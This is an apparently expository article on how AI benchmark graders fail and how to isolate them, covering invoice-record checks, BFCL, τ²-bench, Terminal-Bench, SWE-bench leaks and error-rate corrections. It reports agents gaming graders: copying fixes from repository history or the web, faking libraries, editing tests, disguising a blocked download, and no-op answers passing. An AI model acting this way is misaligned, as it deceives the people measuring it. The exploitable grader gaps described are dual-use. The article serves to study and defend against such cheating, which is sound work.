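 "date": "4 March 2026",
 "items": [{"price": 12.5, "name": "paper"},
           {"price": 30,   "name": "ink"}]}
```

Another candidate copies the reference but gives the total as 45.20. Exact text match rejects both, but the rearranged record is correct because field order doesn't matter in JSON and 12.5 and 12.50 are the same number.

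A *JSON schema* lists a record's required fields and the type of each value, and it can set limits such as a minimum. A schema for the invoice might require text for the date, a list of items with names and prices, and a total of at least 0. Both candidates fit this schema, because 45.20 and 42.50 are both numbers above 0. Several companies' systems can force a model's output to fit a schema. Nearly every record then passes the schema check, whether or not its values are right.

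The standard schema language can't add up prices, but the author can write a short program that compares their sum with the total. This check rejects 45.20. It still accepts a record in which the model misread the ink as 3.00 and gave a total of 15.50. It would also reject a faithful copy of an invoice that the seller had added up wrongly. The grader needs the right values to catch a consistent misreading.

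| Grader | Rearranged record (correct) | Record with the wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Fails it, wrongly | Fails it |
| Schema | Passes it | Passes it, wrongly |
| Schema, and the prices add up to the total | Passes it | Fails it |
| Same values, comparing dates as text | Fails it, wrongly | Fails it |
| Same values, after converting the dates | Passes it | Fails it |

### Normalizing values and scoring fields

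*Normalization* converts the candidate and the reference to a common form before the grader compares them. Parsing the JSON already removes differences in field order and trailing zeros. Dates need a separate step that turns "4 March 2026" into 2026-03-04.

Too much normalization causes false accepts. The date 03/04/2026 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in most of Europe, so a program that assumes one format may approve the wrong day. Ignoring capitalization is harmless for a city but not for a password. Converting text to numbers makes the postal code 02139 equal to 2139. Sorting a list before comparing it works for invoice items but not for recipe steps. Whoever writes the checker therefore has to choose the rules for each field.

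The grader must then combine the results, either per field or all-or-nothing, which correspond respectively to TravelPlanner's micro and macro pass rates. If a model fills in ten fields on each of 100 invoices and gets 980 of the 1,000 right, its per-field score is 98%, but the share of fully correct records could be from 80% to 98%. That share matters more to a company that pays invoices automatically. Per-field scores help developers see which fields the model gets wrong, but a simple average gives a wrong amount the same weight as a misspelled street.

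If a model omits the first of ten items in a list, a grader that compares items by position may mark all ten wrong. A better grader first matches the items by name, then counts both missing and invented ones. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task, includes a task to find genes whose activity differs between samples. Zhang and colleagues found that the grader for this task looked only at the true genes, so an answer could include any number of false ones without losing marks.

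### Equivalent mathematical answers

The same mathematical answer can be written in many ways. If the reference is √2/2, then 1/√2 is also correct, and 0.707 may or may not be close enough. A rule-based grader finds the final answer in the model's text, parses it as an expression and tests whether it equals the reference. It can check whether the difference between the two simplifies to zero, or evaluate both numerically.

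A grader can compare two formulas by substituting random numbers for the variable. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree for at most ten values of *x*, so testing one whole number drawn at random from a million has at least a 99.999% chance of exposing the difference. Errors are more likely to arise in parsing, since (1, 2) can be a point or an interval, and a grader that expects `5` may fail to parse `x = 5`.

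Yang and colleagues graded competition mathematics with a rule-based program and checked the grades with CompassVerifier-3B, a small language model built to judge answers. The two graders disagreed on 25 of 1,069 answers (2.3%), but this count doesn't show which was right in those cases. The answers were also single values, which are easier to parse than sets or formulas.

Agreement between two graders can't expose a wrong reference answer that both rely on. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, on which a model judge rejected the mathematically correct value in all 18 runs because its reference was different. They also found wrong references in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. On several of its tasks, all 16 combinations of model and agent software gave the same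 answer, which didn't match the reference, and manual inspection confirmed that the agents were right.

### Function calls

A function call is also a small record that names a tool and supplies values for its parameters. Other software runs the call. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models can produce such calls from ordinary requests. It has graded the calls both by checking their structure and by running them.

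Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Boston in Celsius. The reference call is the first of these, and a model writes the second:

```
get_forecast(city="Boston", days=1, unit="celsius")
get_forecast(unit="celsius", city="Boston", days=1)
```

Text matching marks the second call wrong because its arguments are in a different order. *Syntax-tree matching* parses both calls into a function name and a set of named arguments. It checks that the function is correct, every required argument is present, no unknown arguments appear, and each value has the right type and is on a list of accepted values. It relies on names, which CodeBLEU's tree comparison discards.

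The lists of accepted values are the weak point. If the list for the city contains only "Boston" and "Boston, MA", the grader fails "Boston, Massachusetts". No list can cover every good subject line for an email. The grader also gives no credit for reaching the same result through different calls, such as looking up Boston's coordinates and requesting the forecast for that location.

Grading by execution means running the candidate and the reference and comparing what they return. This accepts any spelling of the city that the weather service understands. But a wrong call can return the right result by coincidence, as a wrong database query can. If Boston will be equally warm on both days, a call with `days=2` might pass. With live data, the forecast may also change between the two runs. If the grader allows a margin for this, some wrong calls will pass.

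Calls that spend money or send messages can't run for real, so benchmarks simulate the systems they affect, and the grader can inspect what changed. BFCL does this for conversations with several requests. It also checks that the model made certain calls, because a call that only looks something up doesn't change the simulation.

Some BFCL requests don't fit any of the available functions. The right response to these is to make no call, so a model that never calls a function passes all of them.

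In Shi and colleagues' tests on 123 of BFCL's 3,641 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both agent programs they used. It scored 73.4% against 79.1% in the first program and 68.3% against 76.4% in the second, OpenAI's Codex. In Codex, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5-mini on most of the study's other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 may have lost points on BFCL by wording its arguments in ways the lists of accepted answers don't include, but the published scores don't show which calls failed or why.

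### The database an agent leaves behind

In τ-bench, an agent works for a company such as an airline. It talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to look up and change records in a simulated database. The grader compares the final database with the one that the reference actions produce.

A task that Zhang and colleagues describe from its successor, τ²-bench, shows the value of comparing the whole database. A customer wants to remove a passenger from a reservation, which the airline doesn't allow, and to book the cheapest direct round trip from New York to the West Coast. A correct run leaves the old reservation unchanged and adds a booking for $106 with one free bag. A grader that checked only for the new booking would also pass an agent that had canceled the old reservation.

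The final database is better evidence than the conversation, as in Anthropic's flight-booking example. In a banking task, Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted the call that records the customer's identity check. The conversation still included the customer's date of birth. The benchmark's grader rejected the run because the database had no record of the check. A grading program written by a language model accepted the run because it treated the conversation as proof.

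But some of an agent's duties, such as giving the customer correct information, don't change the database. τ²-bench can therefore also require certain calls or look for certain text in the agent's messages. Each task specifies which of these checks count.

Database comparison can cause false rejects when several final states are acceptable. For example, if two flights share the lowest price but the reference contains only one, an agent that books the other is marked wrong. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to include every state that a successful agent could reach, and to check the parts of the environment that should stay the same.

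### When doing nothing passes

In their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues tested the graders for 146 τ²-bench tasks with candidates derived from each task's reference actions. Some candidates were near-misses, with one step missing or one value slightly wrong.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader caught every planted error | 89 |
| It rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
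| The no-op passed the database comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the second row, the graders caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skips a required step on one of them has roughly an even chance of passing.

The 24 tasks in the last row all come from the airline part of the benchmark, and their reference actions don't change the database. An agent that does nothing therefore reaches the right final state, even though the customer still needs an answer. Only one of these tasks checks the agent's messages for required information, so an agent that never replies gets full marks on the other 23.

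Zhu and colleagues reported this problem in the original τ-bench in 2025. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the 2026 audit, the same strategy would earn full marks on at least 23 of 146 tasks, or 16%. The audit also includes banking tasks, none of which has this problem, so the lower figure doesn't show that the airline tasks have improved.

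None of the τ²-bench graders rejected a correct candidate in the audit, but these candidates differed from the reference only in harmless ways, such as an extra lookup. The audit didn't test whether the graders accept a different but equally good booking.

### Looking for words in a reply

Checking the agent's messages would catch an agent that sends none, but simple text searches can introduce other grading errors. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites modeled on real ones, grades some tasks by searching the agent's answer for a reference string. Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems with this string matching inflate agents' measured performance by 5.2%.

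A grader that searches for the word "refunded" accepts "The order has not been refunded". It also accepts an answer that lists every possible status of the order. Requiring the whole answer to match prevents both errors, but it also rejects the correct answer "The order was refunded". If the expected answer is just "yes" or a small number, a guess may be enough to pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend handling negation and equivalent wording, and choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess or list.

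### The files an agent leaves behind

In Terminal-Bench, agents work through a command line, and each task has its own tests for the files and programs they leave behind. Such tests can check whether an answer is correct as well as whether it has the right form. In one task from the related TB-Science benchmark, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The supplied placeholder always returns the center of the plate, which is a valid position. The tests run the program on seven recordings of damaged plates and require every answer to be within 2 centimeters of the damage, so the placeholder fails.

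An agent graded on its final state also doesn't need to announce that it has finished. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, six agent runs on Terminal-Bench and AppWorld reached a resource limit, but their final states passed. AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and Yang and colleagues counted an AppWorld task as solved only if the final state passed every check.

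Zhang and colleagues audited 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. They cut the reference scripts short or damaged the output files, for example by deleting a record or multiplying a number by 1.1. The tests rejected 89 of the 133 resulting candidates and accepted 44. On inspection, 34 of the accepted candidates still met every requirement, and the other ten, from six tasks, were false accepts. If the 89 rejections were all correct, the tests missed about 10% of the wrong candidates. The same calculation for TB-Science gives a miss rate of about 5%.

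These rates are much lower than the 47% of near-misses that passed on the weaker τ²-bench tasks, but many of the planted errors were cruder, such as an empty file, which a test can easily detect. The audit also excluded half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on Zhang and colleagues' computers. That seems to reflect their setup more than the tasks, since Yang and colleagues found that the reference passed and a no-op failed on 62 of the 66.

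The results were worse for Agents' Last Exam. On 27 of 82 tasks (33%), Zhang and colleagues ran a candidate that the grader misjudged, either accepting a wrong one or rejecting a correct one. Three examples show what the graders overlooked:

- One task involves processing customer transactions. The grader compares five overall counts but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. Assigning every transaction to "unknown customer" earns full marks.
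- Another is a statistical analysis of survival times. The grader searches the program's text for five patterns and never runs it. A single line that does nothing can contain all five, so a solution with random survival times passes.
- A third grader makes the opposite mistake and gives a score of 0 for standard commands to SLURM, a system that schedules jobs on shared computers.

A language model read the grading programs to find these flaws, and a second model tried to refute each finding. Of the 158 reported flaws that survived, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Most of the rest involved missing checks or crashes. Including tasks whose reported flaws nobody confirmed by running a candidate raises the number of tasks from 27 to 62. The true number is probably in between. Of the 70 reported flaws that Zhang and colleagues tested, 36 were confirmed and two were wrong.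 Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks either.

As with the altered patches for SWE-bench, these results don't show how often agents submit wrong candidates that pass.

### Right content in the wrong format

Shi and colleagues roughly estimated how often agents fail because of format. They adapted more than 80 benchmarks to run in one system and selected 82 difficult tasks from them for a new benchmark called Harbor-Index. Two panels of three annotators read the same 182 unsuccessful runs. One of their labels was for answers that were at least partly right but in a form the grader rejected, such as 4.0 instead of 4 or a misspelled field name.

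The combined labels put 15 of the 182 runs (8%) in this group. The first panel chose 12 runs and the second 11, and they agreed on only about half of the combined group. Answers only had to be partly right to be included, so some would also have failed on content, and format alone probably caused fewer than 8% of the failures in this sample. A language model that Shi and colleagues tuned to apply the same labels flagged only six runs, so it isn't a reliable way to count such cases on a larger scale.

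Marking an output down for its format is fair if the specification states that format. Zhu and colleagues call this a true failure, and I agree because the wrong format can cause errors in the software that reads the output. If the invoice record goes to accounting software that reads only dates like 2026-03-04, then "4 March 2026" will cause an error. If the specification had required that format, failing the rearranged record would have been fair.

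Other tasks require a format that their instructions don't state. Shi and colleagues describe an AA-LCR task that accepts "0.304" but rejects "30.4 percentage points", although the instructions don't mention units. In a task from SWE-Bench Pro, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests and failed the other six because those require a data format missing from the description. In a third task, the instructions show a matrix as lines of text, but the hidden tests require arrays. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

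Some requirements are unstated but easy to discover. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 of the 100 contest problems that Yang and colleagues gave it. Six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a mathematics library that the instructions didn't forbid but the grading environment didn't have. The model could have run its code in the same environment and seen the error, but it submitted those six programs without running them. All six passed once the library was installed, which raised the score to 99. Yang and colleagues kept the official 93, which is reasonable for a test of whether a model checks its work, though 99 is a better measure of its ability to solve the problems.

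For Harbor-Index, every check had to follow from the instructions or the environment. Reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks they examined as broken. But people often disagree about what instructions imply. When two panels looked for runs that had failed because of a requirement missing from the instructions, one found 16 and the other 34. The panels agreed so little that Shi and colleagues left this failure label out of their main results.

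A benchmark can avoid part of this dispute by reporting form and content separately. If the invoice task required dates in the form 2026-03-04, the rearranged record would fail on form but get full marks for its values. A developer would then know that the model read the invoice correctly and only got the date format wrong.

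## Keeping the tests hidden and the grader isolated

Organizers of a programming contest can hide tests by not publishing them, but that isn't enough for an agent, which usually works through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. With a shell, an agent can read files, install software, download web pages and change the computer that will later run the tests. The benchmark's operator has to keep the tests and the developer's fix out of the agent's reach, including in the repository's history and online. The operator also has to keep the agent's edits out of the grading code and run the tests in an environment that the agent hasn't touched.

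Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish two ways these precautions can fail. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score. Solution contamination happens during the run, so it can affect even a model that is older than the benchmark and can't have memorized it.

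### Copied fixes

Git, which most projects use to track changes, stores a project's earlier versions. SWE-bench tasks start from an old version, but some of the prepared environments also contained later ones, including the fix. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found this problem in the non-Python tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. They deleted the later versions and compared eight models' scores on 300 tasks before and after. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. Each model ran only once under each condition, so a difference of 2.0 points, or six tasks, could be chance.

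An agent with open network access can also look for the fix online, because the repaired project is public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding-assistant company Cursor, Jain measured the combined effect of access to repository history and the network. The restricted setup replaced each repository's history with a single version and allowed downloads only from approved package registries.

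| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| *SWE-bench Multilingual* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The older Opus 4.6's score barely changed, which suggests that the restrictions didn't make the tasks much harder. Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the table.

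A model that copies a fix might also have been able to write one. Jain used another model to review the transcripts of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Those runs make up about 55% of all the tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points under restrictions, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying.

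Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern while building SWE-Bench Pro V2. A model had copied solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). The 114 it no longer solved were 16% of all 731 tasks.

They also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation between runs would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the leaks probably explain most of the 186.

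The share of runs in which agents look for a fix varies widely. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs had succeeded by consulting newer code. In Jain's audit, Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of runs. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Some of this variation comes from the instructions, as Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model won't look for fixes because an earlier one didn't. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied fixes from the repository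 history.

### The locked protocol

Two findings from 2026 support treating the agent as a possible adversary. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated audit that obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving a task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, August 2026) examined agents that attacked another company during an OpenAI evaluation, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

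Dan and colleagues run SWE-Bench Pro V2 under what they call a locked protocol:

1. Before the run, the operator removes the fix from the repository's history.
2. While the agent works, its sandbox can connect only to the model. The operator also disables web tools that run outside the sandbox, because the network lock doesn't affect them.
3. When the agent finishes or its time runs out, the operator's software saves its changes to the repository as a patch.
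4. The software applies the patch in a clean container, a fresh copy of the task's original environment.
5. The verifier resets the test files, adds the hidden tests and runs them. This result determines the grade.

The network lock allows one address and blocks everything else. SWE-Bench Pro Verified instead blocks a list of sites, which leaves any unlisted site open. That is a risk because one agent in Jain's study found an online copy of SWE-bench that included hidden tests and gold patches. Opus 5 visited code-hosting sites when the network was open, and Dan and colleagues' lock stopped all of these visits. It also blocked a download request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to the model.

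Extracting the patch automatically prevents false rejects. Zheng and colleagues ran the model GLM 5.1 in the agent program OpenClaw with two ways of submitting its work. When the model had to write out the patch as text, it solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches couldn't be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. When it edited the files and the operator's software extracted the patch, it solved 71.2%.

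The clean container excludes changes the agent made outside the patch. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the sandbox the agent had just used. The verifier restored the test files but not the other software there, and Dan and colleagues confirmed that a scripted agent could pass without editing any source code. Some real agents built fake versions of libraries they couldn't download. Their patches passed in the sandbox but failed in the clean container, where the fake libraries didn't exist. Rejecting these patches was right whatever the agents intended, because they wouldn't have worked on a user's computer either.

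If the two environments give different grades, the operator's software grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results. This reduces the effect of flaky tests.

CAISI found that five models had changed test files during SWE-bench Verified runs, but none gained from it because the grader restores those files before scoring. This reset has to cover test data too. One task in SWE-Bench Pro required a change to a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also replace. The old verifier couldn't apply the hidden tests over the agent's edit, so it failed correct patches. Such conflicts affected 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and none after Dan and colleagues extended the reset. The new verifier also deletes compiled copies of Python files, because leftover copies had sometimes caused the tests to run against the old code instead of the agent's.

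A grader must also detect when its tests don't run. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a grader that adds the hidden tests only after the agent's process has ended, then checks that the testing software can find them. If the software finds none, the candidate fails. Without this check, a candidate could pass simply because no tests ran.

### Grading whole programs

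Some tasks ask for a complete program or a faster library instead of a small patch. The grader then has to build and run a lot of the agent's code, so a clean container isn't enough protection. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) grades such work in a separate container and rebuilds the program from source instead of trusting a prebuilt copy. The program runs under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score.

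They also attacked their own verifiers during development and repaired each weakness they found. One early verifier measured a 194-fold speedup for code that only stored its answers to repeated inputs, while the reference solution was 38 times faster than the starting code. The verifier now changes the inputs for every timed call.

An operator can hide the grading tests and still give the agent other tests to work with. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures cheating with impossible versions of coding tasks, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored that performance, although an agent could still write code that handled only the tested cases. Many steps in *Multi-step SWE* therefore come with public checks, while the verifier mostly uses different cases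 that the agent can't see.

### What isolation misses and what it costs

The locked protocol can't stop a model from recalling a fix it memorized in training. Zeng and colleagues can't rule out memorization either, although agents in 56 of their 69 tasks can reach only the model.

Another gap is that an agent can add an imitation of a missing library to the repository. The imitation becomes part of the patch, so the clean container installs it with everything else. To catch this, Dan and colleagues check patches for redirected dependencies and for large new directories that resemble outside libraries. They also scan the transcripts of the agents' runs for successful downloads and changes to installed packages. These audits depend on recognizing suspicious behavior, so they give less assurance than the network lock.

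CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that models reviewing transcripts be given the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. CAISI combines the judgments of several reviewing models because a single model occasionally makes mistakes. Its published cheating rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases.

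Isolation can also remove information that a developer would normally use. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its ban on web access cuts agents off from pages and images linked in some issues. It also bans two commands for viewing a repository's history. Where it can't disable them, it marks any otherwise successful run that used one as failed. That rule can reject a correct patch even if the agent looked only at older versions, as developers ordinarily do. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting only the later versions.

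The right amount of access depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. CAISI runs coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. Jain notes that broad access can be part of the task if the aim is to test how well an agent uses the information around a real project. A score from such a test should be labeled when it appears beside one from a locked sandbox. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify an internet setting, and CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running the benchmark with internet access while they had not.

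### Secrecy and public scrutiny

An operator can hide tests from an agent during a run without keeping them secret from everyone else. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, about 30% of which it judged broken, only because outsiders can read the instructions and tests. Published transcripts also help. After users discovered that SWE-bench environments contained later versions of the code, they could use the leaderboard's logs to assess how much this had affected past results.

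The main advantage of a private benchmark is that models are less likely to have trained on its answers. But *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that the owner of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that secrecy doesn't stop developers from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

Private tests may not reduce gaming consistently. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks whose private tests weighted the measured skills differently from the public tests. Making all the tests private lowered the study's measure of gaming on some benchmarks but raised it on three, and this increase appeared in all ten simulations that used language models. The study doesn't establish whether any real benchmark behaves this way.

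For repository benchmarks, the evidence favors public tests with strict isolation. The drops of 14 and 21 points in Jain's SWE-Bench Pro results came from access during the run, which an operator can restrict without hiding the tests. Broken tests are a problem of at least similar size, and outsiders can find them only if they can read the tests.

Private tasks are still useful for detecting memorization. An operator can keep most of them private and publish a random sample with its tests and transcripts. If reviewers found 30 of 100 sampled tasks broken, the share of broken tasks in the whole set would probably be between 21% and 39%. But the sample wouldn't identify the other broken tasks, so the operator would still have to let independent reviewers examine the private set.

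## How grading errors change reported success rates

Even when the grader is isolated, tests can accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. False accepts raise the reported success rate and false rejects lower it, so the two errors partly cancel out.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Three quantities determine the reported rate:

- *p* is the true success rate, the share of candidates that are correct.
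- *a* is the false-accept rate, the share of wrong candidates that the grader passes.
- *b* is the false-reject rate, the share of correct candidates that the grader fails.

The grader passes a share 1 − *b* of the correct candidates and a share *a* of the wrong ones:

```
reported rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a
```

Suppose *p* is 0.60, *a* is 0.085 and *b* is 0.24. For 1,000 candidates, this gives:

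| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| 600 correct candidates | 456 | 144 |
| 400 wrong candidates | 34 | 366 |

The grader passes 490 candidates, so the reported rate is 49%, which is 11 points too low. Collecting the terms that contain *p* shows how the error varies with ability:

```
reported rate = a + (1 − a − b)p
```

With these error rates, a model that solves nothing scores 8.5% and a model that solves everything scores 76%. Each percentage point of true success adds 0.675 points to the reported score, so a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 6.75 points. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about 2.2 times as many tasks.

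The two errors balance when *p* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is about 26% here. Scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives:

```
p = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)
```

For a reported rate of 0.49, this is 0.405/0.675, or 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that judge answers. It works for hidden tests too, under three conditions:

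- Someone has to estimate *a* and *b* from a sample of candidates whose correctness is known.
- The two rates must add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the grader passes the same share of wrong candidates as of correct ones, so the score contains no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator gets small.
- The rates in the sample must also hold for the candidates behind the reported score.

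The correction also magnifies sampling error. On 500 tasks, a reported rate of 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and dividing by 0.675 widens it to 6.5. Uncertainty about *b* can add even more error. If an auditor checks 50 correct patches and finds that the tests failed 12 of them, the estimate of *b* is 24%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The corrected success rate would then be between 52% and 75%.

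Sometimes the formula returns an impossible value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews are similar. In a check on 164 pairs, the model wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar (3.2%). If it labels less than 3.2% of the pairs in a new set as similar, the corrected share is negative, and the study replaces it with zero. The correction also assumes that the error rates from the 164 pairs apply to all 65,704 pairs.

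The correction can't help if a grader misses every defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in a batch of agent conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't return a positive number when the reported defect rate is zero.

### When error rates differ between models

If every model has the same *a* and *b*, grading errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the expected order. If the error rates differ between models, the order can reverse. Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks and has the error rates above, so it scores 49%. Model B solves only 55% but tends to make the same choices as the original developers, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches. Model B then scores 53.3%, more than four points ahead of model A. Memorized or copied fixes could give model B this advantage.

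Error rates can also differ because one model is stronger. Suppose that 24 tasks out of 100 have tests that reject every correct patch, while the other 76 have perfect tests. A weak model solves 40 tasks, all among the 76, so it scores 40% and *b* is 0. A strong model solves all 76 and 14 of the other tasks. Its true rate is 90%, but it scores 76% and *b* is 16%. This pattern is plausible on SWE-bench Verified, where Aggarwal and Hu found that their judges flagged harder tasks as over-specified more often. Unfair tests would then lower the best models' scores the most.

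Correcting both models with a single pair of error rates would therefore be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an estimator that uses a hand-checked sample of one model's own answers. In its simplest form, it works like this:

```
true rate ≈ correct share of the sample
            + (pass rate on all tasks − pass rate on the sample)
```

If reviewers find that 62% of the sampled answers are correct, and the grader passes 50% of the sample and 49% of all answers, the estimated success rate for all answers is 61%. This method doesn't assume that the grader treats all models alike, but someone has to check a new sample for every model.

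### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The startup Datacurve published estimates of both errors in May 2026, along with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, and ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, allowing for 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch did what the task asked. According to Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026), 789 and 735 trials were reviewed.

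| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches passed | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct patches failed | 24.0% | 1.1% |

Accounts differ on what the 8.5% and 24% are percentages of. VentureBeat reports that the SWE-Bench Pro tests "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time", which suggests that the 24% is a share of the correct patches. Noqta describes the 8.5% as roughly one in twelve successes, which would make it a share of the patches that passed. But both report that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, which fits only if the two percentages are shares of all trials and add up to 32.5%. If they were shares of the wrong and the correct patches respectively, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of the two and couldn't exceed 24%.

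The figures therefore can't be used directly as *a* and *b*. As shares of all trials, however, they can be added and subtracted:

```
true rate = reported rate − false accepts + false rejects
```

For SWE-Bench Pro, this means that the average score in the audit was 15.5 points too low. For DeepSWE, the difference is 0.8 points. Finding *a* and *b* also requires the share of patches that passed. If it was 50% on SWE-Bench Pro, then 65.5% of the patches were correct and 34.5% were wrong:

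```
a = 8.5 / 34.5 = 25%
b = 24 / 65.5  = 37%
```

These rates are much worse than 8.5% and 24%. A true gap of 10 points would appear as only 3.9.

Noqta argues that such errors explain why the models' scores span about 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. At these rates, a true spread of 70 points would shrink to 27. But differences in difficulty probably explain part of the wider spread on DeepSWE. Its tasks are much larger, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE. If it couldn't solve any SWE-Bench Pro tasks, false accepts would give it only about 25% there.

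The audit has several weaknesses. All the trials on a task share the same tests, so 789 trials provide much less evidence than 789 separate tasks would. If each task's tests rejected either all correct patches or none, 24% would correspond to about 7 of the 30 tasks, and the share for the whole benchmark could be from 12% to 41%. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison, and a mistake by its judge looks the same as a mistake by the tests. The judge's verdicts rarely differed from the DeepSWE test results, which is some evidence that it didn't make many random errors, but it may have missed the same faults as the tests. The deletion experiment in *Veritas* suggests that some of those tests are weak.

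Copied fixes complicate the results further. A copied fix works, so passing it isn't a false accept. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of their SWE-Bench Pro trials. These copies made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. Noqta counts 38 improper passes, 33 of them copied, but 8.5% of 789 trials is about 67, and it is unclear how many of those were copies.

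The audit's rates can't apply to every model. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. If the tests had wrongly failed that model on 24% of the tasks, it couldn't have scored above 76%.

### Opposite corrections on SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues regraded passing SWE-bench Verified patches with stronger tests and showed that reported scores were too high. Aggarwal and Hu instead regraded failed patches, using relaxed tests, and showed that scores were too low. Each study used 30 leading submissions.

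| | Stronger tests | Relaxed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches regraded | 11,041 that had passed | 2,186 that had failed |
| Verdicts reversed | 2,184 | 1,331 |
| Change in success rates | 14.6 points lower on average | 7 to 12 points higher |
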